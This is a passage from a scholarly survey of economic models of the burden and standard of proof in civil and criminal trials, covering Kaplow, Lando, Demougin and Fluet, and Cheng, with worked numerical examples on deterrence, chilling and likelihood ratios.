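In *Optimal Proof Burdens, Deterrence, and the Chilling of Desirable Behavior* (2011), Kaplow accepted the mathematics but denied that the deterrence-maximising rule was preponderance. He derived the same rule from a model in which people choose between a harmful act and a benign one. Lowering the threshold of proof raises the probability of a sanction for both acts. Deterrence is greatest at the threshold where a small reduction would raise both probabilities equally. Lowering the threshold further would raise the probability more for the benign act, making that act relatively less attractive.

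Preponderance, as Kaplow understands it, is a test of the posterior, so the result depends on how many people commit harmful acts. If F is the share of people who choose the benign act, the preponderance threshold satisfies

1 − F = r × F.

The two conditions agree only if F is one half. In the surgeons' example, extending liability from grade one to grade two adds 0.20 to a careful surgeon's risk and 0.30 to a careless one's, so r is about 0.67. Because r is below 1, the extension improves deterrence. But if 80% of surgeons are careful, preponderance in Kaplow's sense rules out the extension, because it requires r to be at most 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Kaplow named Demougin and Fluet's 2008 article and a 2002 paper by the Danish scholar Henrik Lando as giving the wrong impression.

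In *When is the Preponderance of the Evidence Standard Optimal?*, Lando (2002) distinguishes standards based on the evidence from standards based on the probability of guilt. He defines preponderance as an evidence-based standard, under which a court imposes a sanction if and only if the evidence was more likely to arise from a violation than from lawful conduct. He counts only information about the disputed act as evidence. This includes witness testimony but excludes the defendant's race, social class or criminal record, which indicate only what type of person the defendant is. He criticises the legal scholar Frederick Schauer and the economist Richard Zeckhauser for equating preponderance with a 50% probability of guilt.

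To show that a likelihood ratio need not express a belief about guilt, Lando uses the standard economic model of an employer who cannot observe how hard an employee works. The employer designs a contract that makes hard work worthwhile, and can therefore infer that the employee will work hard. The contract must still penalise poor results, because otherwise the employee would have no reason to work hard. The penalty depends on how probable poor results are with and without effort, even though the employer has no doubt that the employee worked hard.

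Lando applies the same logic to two subcultures. Hardly anyone in the first would consider theft, while almost everyone in the second steals when it pays. If the police arrest a member of each on identical evidence, a court concerned only with deterrence should reach the same verdict in both cases. This may mean fining a member of the honest group who is probably innocent. Lando accepts this because, on his assumptions, the fine costs society nothing and deters the few potential thieves in that group.

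The disagreement is partly about terminology, and both sides have some legal support. Demougin and Fluet can cite the exclusionary rules and Posner's view that trials should begin with odds of 1 to 1. Kaplow can cite the ordinary meaning of "more likely true than not", and courts sometimes use base rates openly, as in the American predatory pricing cases. Even when a defendant's record is excluded, a judge or juror can still have a general idea of how often surgeons are careless. The deterrence argument supports the common-law standard only to the extent that courts set such beliefs aside, which the model assumes but does not test.

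### When maximum deterrence is not the best policy

Even on Lando's definition, preponderance is a benchmark for idealised conditions. Lando assumes that only efficiency matters, not fairness, that people are indifferent to risk, that sanctions cost society nothing, and that someone who has done nothing wrong may still be sued over the same matter.

The standard of proof should be stricter when sanctions are costly to impose. A sanction based on evidence with a likelihood ratio just above 1 adds almost nothing to deterrence but costs as much to impose as any other. In the table of 1,000 surgeons, the likelihood rule leads to 330 awards, compared with 130 under the posterior rule. The 40 additional careful surgeons each prevent a loss of $100,000 at a cost of $40,000 to $50,000, for a total gain of $2 million to $2.4 million, or $10,000 to $12,000 for each of the 200 additional awards. If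 litigating and collecting an award costs more than that, the stricter rule is better. Lando treats risk aversion the same way. A risk-averse surgeon still responds to deterrence, but bearing the risk of a mistaken judgment is now itself a loss.

Lando thought that earlier work had paid too little attention to the last of his conditions. Someone who decides not to commit a murder leaves no victim, so there is no investigation and no risk of a mistaken conviction for that crime. A court might still convict the person of a murder that someone else committed, but killing would not remove that risk. False positives therefore do not reduce the benefit of obeying the law for potential murderers, although they do for surgeons.

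If only harmful acts led to trial in the four-grade example, deterrence would rise from 0.45 to 0.75, 0.90 and 1.00 as liability extended to each further grade. A court that cared only about deterrence would then convict everyone, and a demanding standard would need some other justification. Lando's argument applies to conduct that can lead to a lawsuit or a penalty whether or not it was lawful, such as driving, performing a contract or treating patients.

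A very large penalty could also deter too much. Raising the threshold of proof would correct this, but Lando prefers to keep preponderance and spend less on enforcement, such as traffic monitoring, because this saves money and changing the standard of proof does not. He also argues that if deterrence is the only aim, the penalty should not rise with the strength of the evidence. The full penalty should apply whenever the evidence favours a violation, however slightly, and no penalty should apply when it points the other way.

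Fluet (2006), in *Liability Rules under Evidentiary Uncertainty*, reached a less favourable result for preponderance by assuming instead that care is a matter of degree and that injurers can pay for the whole loss. Under strict liability, injurers then take the right amount of care because they bear the full cost of any accident. Under a negligence rule, a little more care makes an accident less likely and also makes the injurer less likely to look negligent if one happens. When the evidence is good enough, a bare preponderance standard makes the combined benefit to injurers so large that they take too much care.

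Fluet concludes that courts should find negligence only if insufficient care is more likely than due care by some margin. At the right margin, an outsider who knew only that an accident happened and that the injurer won would infer that the injurer most likely took exactly the care the law requires. He suggests that defensive medicine, ordering tests or treatment mainly to avoid lawsuits, results less from mistakes by courts than from a standard of proof that is too low. Whether a bare preponderance is best therefore depends on whether injurers would otherwise take too little care or too much.

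### When mistakes matter in themselves

The basic model counts mistaken judgments only for their effect on behaviour. In *Deterrence vs Judicial Error*, which appeared in a journal in 2005, Demougin and Fluet let society also dislike mistakes for their own sake. Society then wants to minimise

cost of care + expected accident losses + λ × probability of judicial error,

where λ measures how much it dislikes errors. If λ is zero, maximum deterrence is best. If λ is positive, a negligence rule should generally sacrifice some deterrence to avoid mistakes.

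A court can achieve the same lower level of deterrence with either a strict standard or a lax one. Liability on grade one alone gives deterrence of 0.40. So does liability on grades one and two plus two-thirds of grade-three cases, since 0.50 − 2/3 × 0.15 = 0.40. Both rules induce the same care but lead to different numbers of errors. Leaving aside the accident rates, the expected errors per 1,000 surgeons are as follows.

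| Share of surgeons who are careful | Strict standard | Lax standard |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 150 | 390 |
| 20% | 450 | 210 |

The strict standard is better when most people are careful, because most of the people it lets off deserve to be let off, and the lax standard is better when most people are careless.

Lawyers could describe both standards as demanding, but with the burden of persuasion on different parties. Where carelessness is rare, the victim must show that the evidence is more than k times as likely under low care as under high care, with k above 1. Where carelessness is common, the injurer must prove due care to a similarly high standard. The burden falls on the party whose claim is initially less likely, and the court has to use the prior to identify that party. The value of k also varies by type of case, moving closer to 1 as accidents become more harmful, because deterrence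 then matters more relative to error.

These features resemble those of the civil-law systems that Sherwin and Clermont described. Sherwin and Clermont's explanation was that the common law minimises errors and the civil law seeks legitimacy. Demougin and Fluet nearly reverse this. In their account, the common law aims at deterrence, and the civil law may give more weight to deciding individual cases correctly. They also suggest that a vague standard may help a court that has to balance two aims differently in each type of case.

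The model shows that a concern for error could produce such rules, but not that it did, and Demougin and Fluet do not claim to have settled the matter. It is also unclear whether civil-law systems have a higher standard at all. Fluet's later survey, *L'économie de la preuve judiciaire* (2011), cites the legal scholar Michele Taruffo for the view that *intime conviction* may mean only that judges are free to weigh the evidence. The survey also notes that the Civil Code of Quebec expressly adopts the balance of probabilities, so a codified legal system does not have to set a higher standard.

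### When the parties hold the evidence

Up to this point, the court receives all the available evidence. The main contribution of the 2008 article is to let the parties withhold some of it. Demougin and Fluet assume that both sides have some basic evidence, which the patient must present to start a lawsuit. Either side may also have further evidence, which it can withhold but not forge. When a party presents no further evidence, the court does not know whether it is withholding any.

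The likelihood rule still maximises deterrence, provided the court counts silence as evidence. The court should compare the probability of seeing only the basic evidence under low care with the probability of seeing only that evidence under high care. This comparison determines who bears the burden of production. If it favours the patient, the surgeon has to produce further evidence or lose. The burden tends to fall on the party more likely to have further evidence, because that party's silence is more revealing.

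Silence is difficult to interpret because its meaning depends on what the parties expect the court to do. Suppose a basic medical file always identifies grades one and four but cannot distinguish grade two from grade three. A second file would distinguish them. The surgeon has it 90% of the time and the patient 30%, and presenting it costs something, though less than the sum at stake.

Suppose first that everyone expects the patient to win on an ambiguous basic file. The patient sues, and a surgeon whose second file shows grade three produces it. If the surgeon stays silent, either the second file shows grade two or the surgeon does not have it. The probability of an ambiguous file followed by silence is 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.315 under low care, and 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.23 under high care. Because this outcome is more probable under low care, the court finds for the patient, as everyone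 expected.

Now suppose everyone expects the surgeon to win on the ambiguous file. The surgeon then has no reason to pay to present the second file, so the court learns nothing from the surgeon's silence. Patients who lack the second file do not sue. If one sued by mistake, the court would compare the probabilities of the ambiguous file alone, 0.45 under low care and 0.50 under high care, and find for the surgeon. This expectation is also self-fulfilling, even though the court applies the same rule of proof in both cases.

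Deterrence is 0.485 in the first situation and 0.43 in the second, compared with 0.50 if the court always saw both files. The first is better because the surgeon is much more likely to have the second file. In Demougin and Fluet's own numerical example, the plaintiff has the further evidence 80% of the time and the defendant 60%. The plaintiff should bear the burden, but courts may settle into a presumption against the defendant. Demougin and Fluet prove that both outcomes are possible whenever the basic evidence is ambiguous and both sides are sufficiently likely to have more. If neither side is likely to have more, the court can infer little from silence, and only one outcome is possible.

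A legislature or higher court can select the better outcome by telling trial courts who bears the burden of proof. According to Fluet, for example, a 2002 French statute requires a hospital to prove that a patient's infection had an outside cause, rather than requiring the patient to prove that it came from the hospital. But such an instruction covers a whole class of cases, and the party with better access to the evidence may differ from case to case.

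Demougin and Fluet find that a more active judge could adapt the burden to each case. After reading the basic evidence, the judge announces who will lose if nobody produces anything further. Similarly, in German civil procedure, the judge warns a party that the evidence so far is insufficient and enters the warning in the record. Only the efficient outcome remains possible if the announcement binds the judge, or if it is non-binding but the parties believe it whenever it is credible. The judge must still apply preponderance and start from even odds.

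This gives civil-law judges a reason to shift the burden even if they care only about deterrence. Hay and Spier's reason for assigning the burden of production was to save money. Demougin and Fluet acknowledge that the two aims can conflict. Placing the burden on a defendant who can produce the evidence cheaply may encourage more people to sue, and it is unclear how strong that defendant's evidence should then have to be. They also suggest that concern for litigation costs would justify a stricter standard than preponderance, since fewer people would sue. In their 2000 paper, they had found preponderance to be the only efficient standard for a negligence rule when information is costly to produce, so the answer seems to depend on which costs the model includes. By 2008 they doubted that any reasonably simple rules of proof would be efficient once litigation costs were included.

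## Kaplow's case against a fixed threshold, 2011 and 2012

In Demougin and Fluet's basic model, a mistaken judgment does harm only by weakening the incentive to take care. The surgeon operates in any case and chooses only how carefully to do it. Kaplow argued in 2011 that this leaves out a central harm from mistakes, because people also give up useful activities that a court might confuse with harmful ones. Doctors may turn away high-risk patients for fear of malpractice suits, and a firm may forgo a promotional price cut because it looks like predatory pricing. When he added this chilling effect to the model, the best threshold of proof depended on how many acts of each kind a small change in the threshold would discourage, and on how much good or harm those acts would do. No fixed probability, whether 50%, 75% or 95%, is right in general.

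### Two groups of people

Kaplow (2012), in *On the Optimal Burden of Proof*, sets out the model in full. Some people can commit a harmful act, which benefits them but causes an amount of harm h to others. Other people can commit a benign act, which benefits them and harms nobody else. The benefit varies from person to person, and the authorities never observe it. Anyone can instead do nothing and face no sanction.

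The authorities bring a fraction π of all acts, both harmful and benign, before a court. The court imposes a sanction s if the evidence is stronger than the threshold, which happens with probability p_H if the act was harmful and with the lower probability p_B if it was benign. A lower threshold raises both probabilities. People know this in advance, so someone considering a harmful act faces an expected sanction of π × p_H × s and goes ahead only if the benefit is larger. Someone considering a benign act compares the benefit with π × p_B × s.

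Suppose some factories can save money by dumping toxic waste into a river, while others discharge harmless water that looks much the same. Inspectors test one discharge in ten, and the fine is 2,000. If the court finds liability in 50% of toxic-waste cases and 5% of harmless-water cases, the expected sanctions are 100 and 10. If a slightly lower threshold raises the two rates to 55% and 6%, the expected sanctions rise to 110 and 12. The four expected sanctions come from Kaplow's own example, but the factories' circumstances, the fine and the rates of liability are illustrative.

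### Weighing deterrence against chilling

Kaplow assumes that each harmful act does 300 of harm. Lowering the threshold then deters the factories that would save between 100 and 110 by dumping. Those that would save less were already deterred, and those that would save more still dump. Each act the change deters spares others 300 of harm and costs the factory about 105 in savings, for a net gain of about 195. The change also chills harmless discharges worth between 10 and 12 to the factories that make them. Each discharge chilled is a loss of about 11, because no harm is avoided.

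Whether to lower the threshold depends on how many acts fall into these two ranges. Kaplow's example does not specify these counts, so the ones used here are illustrative. If 44 harmful acts fall into the first range, deterring them is worth 44 × 195 = 8,580. If 500 benign acts fall into the second, chilling them costs 500 × 11 = 5,500, and the threshold should be lowered. If there are 1,000 benign acts, the cost is 11,000, and the threshold should stay where it is or rise. The gain and the cost are equal at 780 benign acts.

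At the best threshold, a small change in either direction brings no gain. The condition for this is

n_H × (h − b_H) = r × n_B × b_B,

where

- h is the harm that a harmful act does to others (300);
- b_H is the private benefit of a harmful act at the margin, meaning one whose benefit just equals the expected sanction (about 105);
- b_B is the private benefit of a benign act at the margin (about 11);
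- n_H is the number of harmful acts that one more unit of expected sanction would deter (44/10 = 4.4);
- n_B is the number of benign acts that one more unit of expected sanction would chill (780/2 = 390);
- r is the rate at which p_B rises as p_H rises (one percentage point for every five, or 0.2).

With these figures, both sides equal 858. Kaplow writes n_H as f_H(b_H), the density of private benefits among people who could commit the harmful act. He writes n_B as γ × f_B(b_B), where γ is the number of opportunities for benign acts relative to harmful ones.

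The numbers at the margin can be very different from the total numbers. If nearly all factories already dispose of their waste properly, or if dumping saves so much that nearly all ignore the law, a small change in the threshold deters few of them. Kaplow mentions price fixing as a possible extreme case, because if it is about equally profitable for most firms, the threshold matters a great deal when the expected sanction is close to that profit and hardly at all otherwise. The numbers at the margin can rise and fall as the threshold moves, so the condition may hold at more than one threshold. A lawmaker would then have to compare total welfare at each.

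The right-hand side of the condition is positive, so h must be greater than b_H. The best threshold therefore leaves undeterred some harmful acts that do more harm than good, because deterring more of them would chill too much useful activity.

The calculation also counts the wrongdoer's gain as a benefit to society. This is reasonable for a factory that avoids an expensive disposal process, since disposal uses up real resources, but many people would object to giving a thief's gains any weight. Kaplow accepts that a lawmaker could leave such gains out. In the example, deterring each act would then be worth 300 instead of 195, which favours a lower threshold.

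Demougin and Fluet's deterrence rule, a likelihood ratio above 1, puts the threshold at r = 1. In Kaplow's model, r is only one of the quantities that matter. At the threshold in the example, the evidence is five times as likely to come from toxic waste as from harmless water, so the deterrence rule would set a much lower threshold. The best threshold can also correspond to a likelihood ratio below 1. In Demougin and Fluet's model, lowering the threshold that far would be self-defeating, because it would raise the careful surgeon's risk more than the careless one's. In Kaplow's model, a factory can avoid the risk by discharging nothing, so a lower threshold always deters more dumping. A threshold below 1 may be worthwhile if the waste is dangerous enough and few factories discharge harmless water.

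### Error costs that change with the threshold

In Kaplow's model, the error costs that Kaplan's formula treats as fixed depend on the threshold itself. Suppose the expected sanction for dumping were 275 and rose to 285. The factories deterred by the increase would each lose savings of about 280, so the net gain per act would be only 20. If the expected sanction for a harmless discharge were 60 and rose to 62, each chilled act would be a loss of about 61 instead of 11. As a lower threshold raises expected sanctions, the gain from deterring the next harmful act shrinks and the loss from chilling the next benign act grows. If an analyst measured the two costs under the current threshold and put them into Kaplan's formula, those costs would no longer be correct at the new threshold.

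For this reason, Kaplow calls assuming constant error costs an unsatisfactory shortcut, and gives Rubinfeld and Sappington's 1987 model as an example. In the simpler deterrence model, the shortcut can be harmless when choosing a threshold. Convicting the innocent and acquitting the guilty weaken the same incentive, so the two errors have equal marginal costs at every threshold. An analyst who assigns them equal costs will choose the right threshold even if the amount is wrong, but the wrong amount would matter when deciding how much to spend on enforcement.

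The harm from chilling also depends on how widely the risk of a mistake is spread. If half as many factories faced twice the risk of a test, the expected sanction for a harmless discharge would be 20 instead of 10, and each discharge at the margin would be worth twice as much. Kaplow compares this to a tax, which does more damage when it falls on half as many people at twice the rate. The total loss could still be smaller if few of the discharges were worth about 20.

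### Why the posterior could be any number

The threshold that implements preponderance, which Kaplow reads as a posterior above 50%, satisfies a different condition,

N_H = r × N_B,

where N_H and N_B are the total numbers of harmful and benign acts that people commit. For a 75% standard, the right-hand side is three times as large, and for a 95% standard 19 times as large. The harm, the private benefits and the numbers of acts at the margin do not appear in it.

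In the river example, the following illustrative totals are all compatible with the same best threshold, at which r is 0.2.

| Harmful acts committed | Benign acts committed | Posterior at the best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95,000 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 50% |
| 3,000 | 5,000 | 75% |
| 19,000 | 5,000 | 95% |

The rows differ only in acts that the threshold does not influence. A factory that saves 5,000 by dumping will do so whether the expected sanction is 100 or 110. Such a factory raises the probability that a discharge before the court was toxic, but it does not affect whether changing the threshold would do any good. A 50% threshold is best in the second row, too high in the first, and too low in the last two. Thresholds of 75% and 95% are likewise each best in only one row.

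The best threshold can also change for reasons unrelated to the totals. If the harm is close to zero, almost no evidence should be strong enough for a sanction, since the court would be discouraging acts that do almost no harm. If the harm is enormous and few benign acts resemble the harmful one, weak evidence should be enough. Kaplow concludes that preponderance is not even a rough proxy for the best rule, and that it would be a coincidence if the two came close. His argument also applies to any fixed likelihood ratio, because the best value of r depends on the other quantities in his condition.

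A high posterior does not show that the legal system works well. Kaplow imagines a town where the police ticket parked cars at random, without checking whether the driver paid the meter, and the court upholds half of the tickets by tossing a coin. Paying the meter does not help a driver avoid a ticket, so nobody pays, and everyone the court fines is guilty. But if the law deters almost all harmful acts, most of the people who still come before the court are likely to be innocent, and even an accurate court will make few correct findings of liability relative to its mistakes. Requiring a high probability of guilt can make such a system impossible to maintain. Kaplow cites a 2006 model by Ezra Friedman and Abraham Wickelgren in which requiring a minimum probability of guilt prevents the crime rate from falling below a certain level.

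### Greater harm and higher stakes

If dumping did 600 of harm instead of 300, deterring 44 acts would be worth 495 each, or 21,780 in total. The cost of chilling 780 harmless discharges would still be 8,580, so the court should accept weaker evidence than it would if the harm were 300. Many lawyers have held the opposite. In *Bater v. Bater* (1950), Lord Denning, an English judge, endorsed the view that the worse the crime, the clearer the proof should be.

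One explanation for the disagreement is that serious cases usually involve higher stakes on both sides. If the harm, all the private benefits and the fine were ten times as large, the net gain per deterred act would be 1,950 and the loss per chilled act 110. Expected sanctions would rise in proportion to the benefits, so the same 44 harmful acts and 780 benign acts would be at the margin. The total gain and the total loss would both be 85,800, so the best threshold would not change. The case for stronger proof in serious cases therefore depends on something that grows faster on the side of the innocent, such as the number of people who would give up a useful activity.

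### When a tougher standard punishes more innocent people

A higher threshold makes a mistaken sanction less likely in each benign case, but it also encourages more people to commit benign acts, and some of them will come before the court. Suppose that 2,000 factories discharge harmless water under the lower threshold. Inspectors test 200 of them, and the court wrongly fines 6% of those tested, or 12. Under the higher threshold, the 780 factories at the margin resume their discharges, for a total of 2,780. Inspectors test 278, and the court wrongly fines 5%, or about 14. If there had been 20,000 harmless discharges to begin with, mistaken fines would instead have fallen from 120 to about 104.

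Kaplow gives the exact condition for a small change. A tougher threshold increases the number of mistaken sanctions if

n_B × b_B > N_B.

Raising the threshold can increase the number of innocent people punished if many benign acts are close to the margin compared with the number that people already commit. These extra mistakes are not necessarily a reason to keep the laxer threshold, because the factories that resume their harmless discharges gain more than they expect to lose. A lawmaker who wanted only to minimise the number of innocent people punished would count it as a success whenever the law deterred someone from a harmless activity.

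A tougher threshold can also lower the posterior in cases that only just meet it. Suppose that toughening the threshold raises the number of factories that dump waste from 300 to 344, the number of harmless discharges from 2,000 to 2,780, and the likelihood ratio at the threshold from 4.8 to 5.2. The evidence in these cases is stronger, but the posterior falls from 42% to 39% because harmless discharges have grown proportionally much more than dumping.

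A lawmaker who wants to apply preponderance literally may therefore find several thresholds that qualify, or none. If the posterior at the threshold rises, falls and rises again as the threshold goes up, it may equal 50% at three different thresholds, each consistent with preponderance once people expect the court to use it. If the opportunities are overwhelmingly for benign acts, even the strongest evidence may leave the posterior below 50%. Kaplow shows that both situations are possible, but his model does not show how often they arise, which is an empirical question.

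Unlike a fine, prison harms the prisoner greatly without an equal benefit to anyone else, and the state has to pay for it. Lando had therefore recommended a stricter standard for such sanctions. Kaplow replies that a stricter standard reduces sanctions per case but increases the number of cases, because people change their behaviour in response. In the last example, the court imposes about 28.5 sanctions under the laxer threshold, counting both the guilty and the innocent, and 31.1 under the stricter one. With other numbers the total would fall, so the drawbacks of prison do not by themselves determine which way the threshold should move. The same is true if society regards punishing an innocent person as wrong in itself, and not only for its effects on behaviour.

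### Proof, inspections and fines as substitutes

A lawmaker who wants to deter more dumping can accept weaker evidence or pay for more inspections. In the example, lowering the threshold raises the expected sanction from 100 to 110 for harmful discharges and from 10 to 12 for harmless ones. Testing 11% of discharges instead of 10%, at the original threshold, raises the expected sanctions to 110 and 11. Both options deter the same 44 harmful discharges, but extra inspections chill only the harmless discharges worth between 10 and 11. If the 780 harmless discharges chilled by the lower threshold are spread evenly in value from 10 to 12, extra inspections chill only 390 of them, and the loss falls from 8,580 to about 4,095. More inspections are then the better choice if they cost less than the 4,485 saved.

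Inspections separate toxic discharges from harmless ones better than a lower threshold does, because they bring in cases of every quality. On average, a toxic discharge that reaches the court is ten times as likely to lead to a fine as a harmless one (50% against 5%). A lower threshold adds only the weakest cases, in which the ratio is five to one, but it requires no extra spending on inspectors. At the best combination of the two, the harm from the last bit of extra chilling caused by weaker proof equals the cost of the inspections that would have avoided it.

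Raising the fine has the same effect as inspecting more often, but without the expense. With a fine of 2,200 and the original threshold, the expected sanctions are again 110 and 11. A lawmaker using the laxer threshold could therefore raise the fine and the threshold together, deter just as much dumping and chill less harmless activity. Kaplow presents this as a new version of an argument by the economist Gary Becker, who showed in 1968 that large fines allow the authorities to spend less on catching offenders. Taken literally, the argument implies that even minor offences should carry the largest possible fine.

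Kaplow acknowledges that this result conflicts with what legal systems do. It depends on sanctions being costless transfers and on people being indifferent to risk. The case for changing the threshold is strongest where the law cannot raise the sanction, which is the situation Demougin and Fluet assumed.

### Monitoring, investigation and auditing

So far the authorities have relied on what Kaplow calls monitoring, in which they post inspectors or patrols who notice a certain fraction of all acts. He also analyses investigation, which begins when someone discovers a harmful act but does not know who committed it, and auditing, in which the authorities examine acts chosen at random.

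| Method | Example | How a benign act comes under scrutiny | What the authorities pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Police patrols | A patrol notices it | The patrols, however many acts people commit |
| Investigation | A murder inquiry | Another person's harmful act prompts an inquiry | Each inquiry, and so each harmful act |
| Auditing | Tax examinations | The authorities select it at random | Each audit, and so a share of all acts |

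Under investigation, deterring a harmful act also saves the cost of an inquiry and removes an occasion on which the authorities might suspect an innocent person. It can therefore be worth deterring even some acts that benefit the person who commits them more than they harm others, which is never the case under monitoring.

A tougher standard can again lead to more mistaken sanctions, here because weaker deterrence leads to more crimes and so to more investigations. Under monitoring, the extra mistakes come from people returning to benign activities. Suppose that 1,000 car thefts a year each lead to an investigation, that one investigation in ten brings an innocent person to court, and that the court convicts 5% of these innocent people. The expected number of mistaken convictions is five a year. If a tougher standard reduces the conviction rate to 4% but thefts increase to 1,300, the expected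 number rises to 5.2. Kaplow thinks this is most plausible when the threshold is already fairly high.

The method of enforcement also affects the posterior. Under monitoring, the court has to consider how common harmful acts are compared with benign ones. Under investigation, it already knows that someone committed the harmful act, so the frequency of such acts is not part of the preponderance condition. The best threshold still depends on that frequency, because each harmful act adds the cost of an inquiry and a risk to the innocent.

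Auditing affects behaviour in the same way as monitoring, but every additional act, harmful or benign, adds to the expected cost of audits. Discouraging a benign act can therefore be a net gain if the act is worth less to the person than society expects to spend on auditing it. Police patrols are similar when each arrest leads to further inquiries and a trial.

Because of these differences, a threshold suited to one method need not suit another, even for acts that do the same amount of harm. Kaplow warns against concluding that the threshold should be lower for investigation and auditing than for monitoring, because the methods apply to different kinds of wrongdoing and catch different proportions of offenders. For example, a patrol may see a driver speeding, but it will rarely witness a murder.

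### The facts a lawmaker would need

One objection to Kaplow's condition is that nobody knows the quantities in it. A lawmaker would have to estimate how many useful activities people would give up if courts accepted slightly weaker evidence, and how much each was worth to them. Kaplow agrees that this is a serious problem and that the quantities vary by type of case, even within contract law.

Kaplow replies that preponderance requires almost the same facts. To find the threshold at which the posterior equals 50%, the lawmaker has to know how many harmful and benign acts people would commit under that threshold. That depends on the expected sanctions and on how private benefits vary among the people who might act. A lawmaker who knows these things can also work out how many acts are at the margin, since that is the rate at which the totals change as the expected sanction rises. The only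 other fact Kaplow's condition requires is the harm, which a civil court usually has to measure anyway to set damages.

This reply is convincing for a lawmaker choosing a threshold from scratch, but less so for a court that already has one. Such a court can roughly estimate the current mix of cases from experience, and Kaplow notes that this mix might confirm that the existing threshold satisfies preponderance. But the court could not learn from it how many people a change in the threshold would deter or chill. The reply also does not apply to Demougin and Fluet's rule, which ignores the prior. That makes it the least demanding of the three rules, but it is the right one only if nobody would give up a useful activity for fear of being held liable by mistake.

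Kaplow also argues that convenience is a poor reason to keep a rule that ignores what matters, since tossing a coin would be easier. But a crude rule that courts apply well could do better than an ideal one that they apply badly, and his practical suggestions allow for this. A lawmaker could estimate the best threshold for a class of cases, find out what threshold judges or jurors apply under various instructions, and choose the wording that comes closest. He cites a survey of American federal judges in which the average probability they attached to each of nine phrases ranged from about 30% to about 90%. Preponderance might be the best instruction for some cases, but only because of how people respond to it.

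An instruction could also describe the consequences directly. In a contract dispute, it could mention that demanding too much proof of a breach encourages people to break their promises, while accepting flimsy proof discourages them from making contracts. Where the main evidence is an instrument reading, such as a driver's blood alcohol level, the law could specify the reading required. Kaplow offers these ideas as thought experiments rather than proposed reforms, because so little is known about how judges and jurors would respond. He suspects that many of them already consider the consequences of a verdict, whatever the official standard. If so, current practice may be closer to the best threshold than the preponderance rule is, and persuading jurors to follow the rule more literally could make matters worse.

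## Replies to Kaplow and later models, 2013 to 2026

Kaplow takes preponderance to mean a probability above 50% and judges it by its effect on social welfare. Scholars of evidence law who defended the standard after 2012 disputed that definition, the welfare test or both, and their defences do not all support the same rule.

### Comparing two stories

In a civil trial, each side usually gives its own account of what happened. Cheng (2013), in *Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof*, argues that preponderance requires the court to choose the more probable of the two accounts, whether or not its probability exceeds 50%. Like Kaplan, he starts from the harm that wrong verdicts cause, and he assumes that a wrong verdict for the plaintiff is as bad as one for the defendant.

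When the only dispute is whether a driver was speeding, the two sides' stories cover every possibility, and Cheng's rule gives the same result as a 50% threshold. The results can differ when other explanations are possible. Suppose a court assigns a 40% probability to the plaintiff's account of a warehouse fire, 35% to the defendant's and 25% to causes that neither side has suggested. The plaintiff wins under Cheng's rule, because 40% is more than 35%, but loses under a 50% threshold.

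Cheng's main argument for comparing stories is that it avoids the conjunction paradox. Suppose an injured driver must prove that the defendant was speeding and that the crash caused her neck injury, and the evidence makes each 60% likely. She has proved each element by a preponderance, but if the two are independent, the probability that both are true is only 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. To reach 50% overall, she would have to prove each to about 71%, so the defendant raises the standard for the first element by disputing the second.

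Cheng compares her story with each alternative separately.

| What happened | Probability |
|---|---|
| The defendant was speeding and the crash caused the injury | 36% |
| The defendant was speeding but the injury was older | 24% |
| The defendant was not speeding but the crash caused the injury | 24% |
| The defendant was not speeding and the injury was older | 16% |

Her story is the most probable of the four, so she wins. The defendant cannot add up the probabilities of the other three because, in Cheng's view, the jury is supposed to settle on one account of events. A party may combine possibilities within one legal element, such as all the speeds below the limit, but not across elements. Kevin Clermont objected that current law does not require a defendant to offer a competing account. Cheng answers that the jury will then construct the best one it can for the defendant.

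Avoiding the paradox this way leads to more mistakes. In 100 lawsuits like this one, the defendant should win 64, but under Cheng's rule the defendant loses all 100. A court that required a 50% probability for the claim as a whole would make 36 errors instead of 64. Cheng concedes that judging each story in isolation is almost certainly not the best rule if trials are meant to maximise welfare. He defends it on the assumption that courts are looking for a single, stable account of the truth.

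Cheng calls his solution entirely general, but his proof assumes that the elements are independent. If the four probabilities in the table were 20%, 40%, 40% and 0%, speeding and causation would each still be 60% likely, but the driver's story would be half as likely as either of two alternatives. The paradox would return, because she would lose despite proving both elements.

### Starting from even odds

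Cheng applies his rule to evidence by setting the prior odds at 1 to 1, because he thinks the parties should start as equals. The plaintiff then wins if the likelihood ratio is above 1. Demougin and Fluet had reached the same rule by considering deterrence rather than fairness between the parties.

Cheng uses the rule to explain why courts distrust some statistics and welcome others. Courts have generally refused to award damages on market shares alone, such as proof that the Blue Bus Company runs 80% of the blue buses in a town where an unidentified blue bus forced a driver off the road. Cheng's explanation is that the likelihood ratio is close to 1, as Demougin and Fluet said of the gatecrashers at the rock concert.

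By contrast, a study's finding of more disease among people exposed to a chemical is much more likely if the chemical causes the disease than if it is harmless, so the ratio is well above 1. Courts accept such studies and sometimes require them.

Cheng acknowledges that, under this explanation, the organiser would lose even if 999 of the 1,000 people at the concert had got in without paying. Most people would probably allow the claim at some lower number.

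Cheng also admits that his rule ignores base rates. He illustrates this with a puzzle by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. A taxi hits someone at night and drives off in a city where 85% of taxis are green and 15% are blue. A witness who identifies either colour correctly 80% of the time says the taxi was blue. Because blue taxis are rare, the probability that the taxi was blue is only 41%. But the likelihood ratio is 4, so a court that started from even odds would hold the blue company liable, and would be wrong more than half the time.

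The same problem arises under *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a doctrine that lets a jury infer negligence from an accident that ordinarily would not happen without it. Suppose surgeons are careless in 200 of 10,000 operations, and accidents happen in 10% of careless operations and 1% of careful ones. An accident is ten times as likely after carelessness, so a court that starts from even odds would find for the patient on the accident alone. Yet 98 of the 118 accidents follow careful surgery. Cheng concludes that if fairness requires courts to start from even odds, the legal system will be less accurate.

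For criminal trials, Cheng instead proposes limiting the risk of convicting an innocent defendant to, say, 5%, and convicting as many guilty defendants as that limit allows. A theorem by the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson shows that the best way to do this is to convict when the likelihood ratio is above some constant k. In the earlier table of four grades of evidence against surgeons, a 5% limit would allow liability on grade one only, so k would be between 1.5 and 9. The limit does not ensure that 95% of those convicted are guilty.

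### Minimising the larger of two risks

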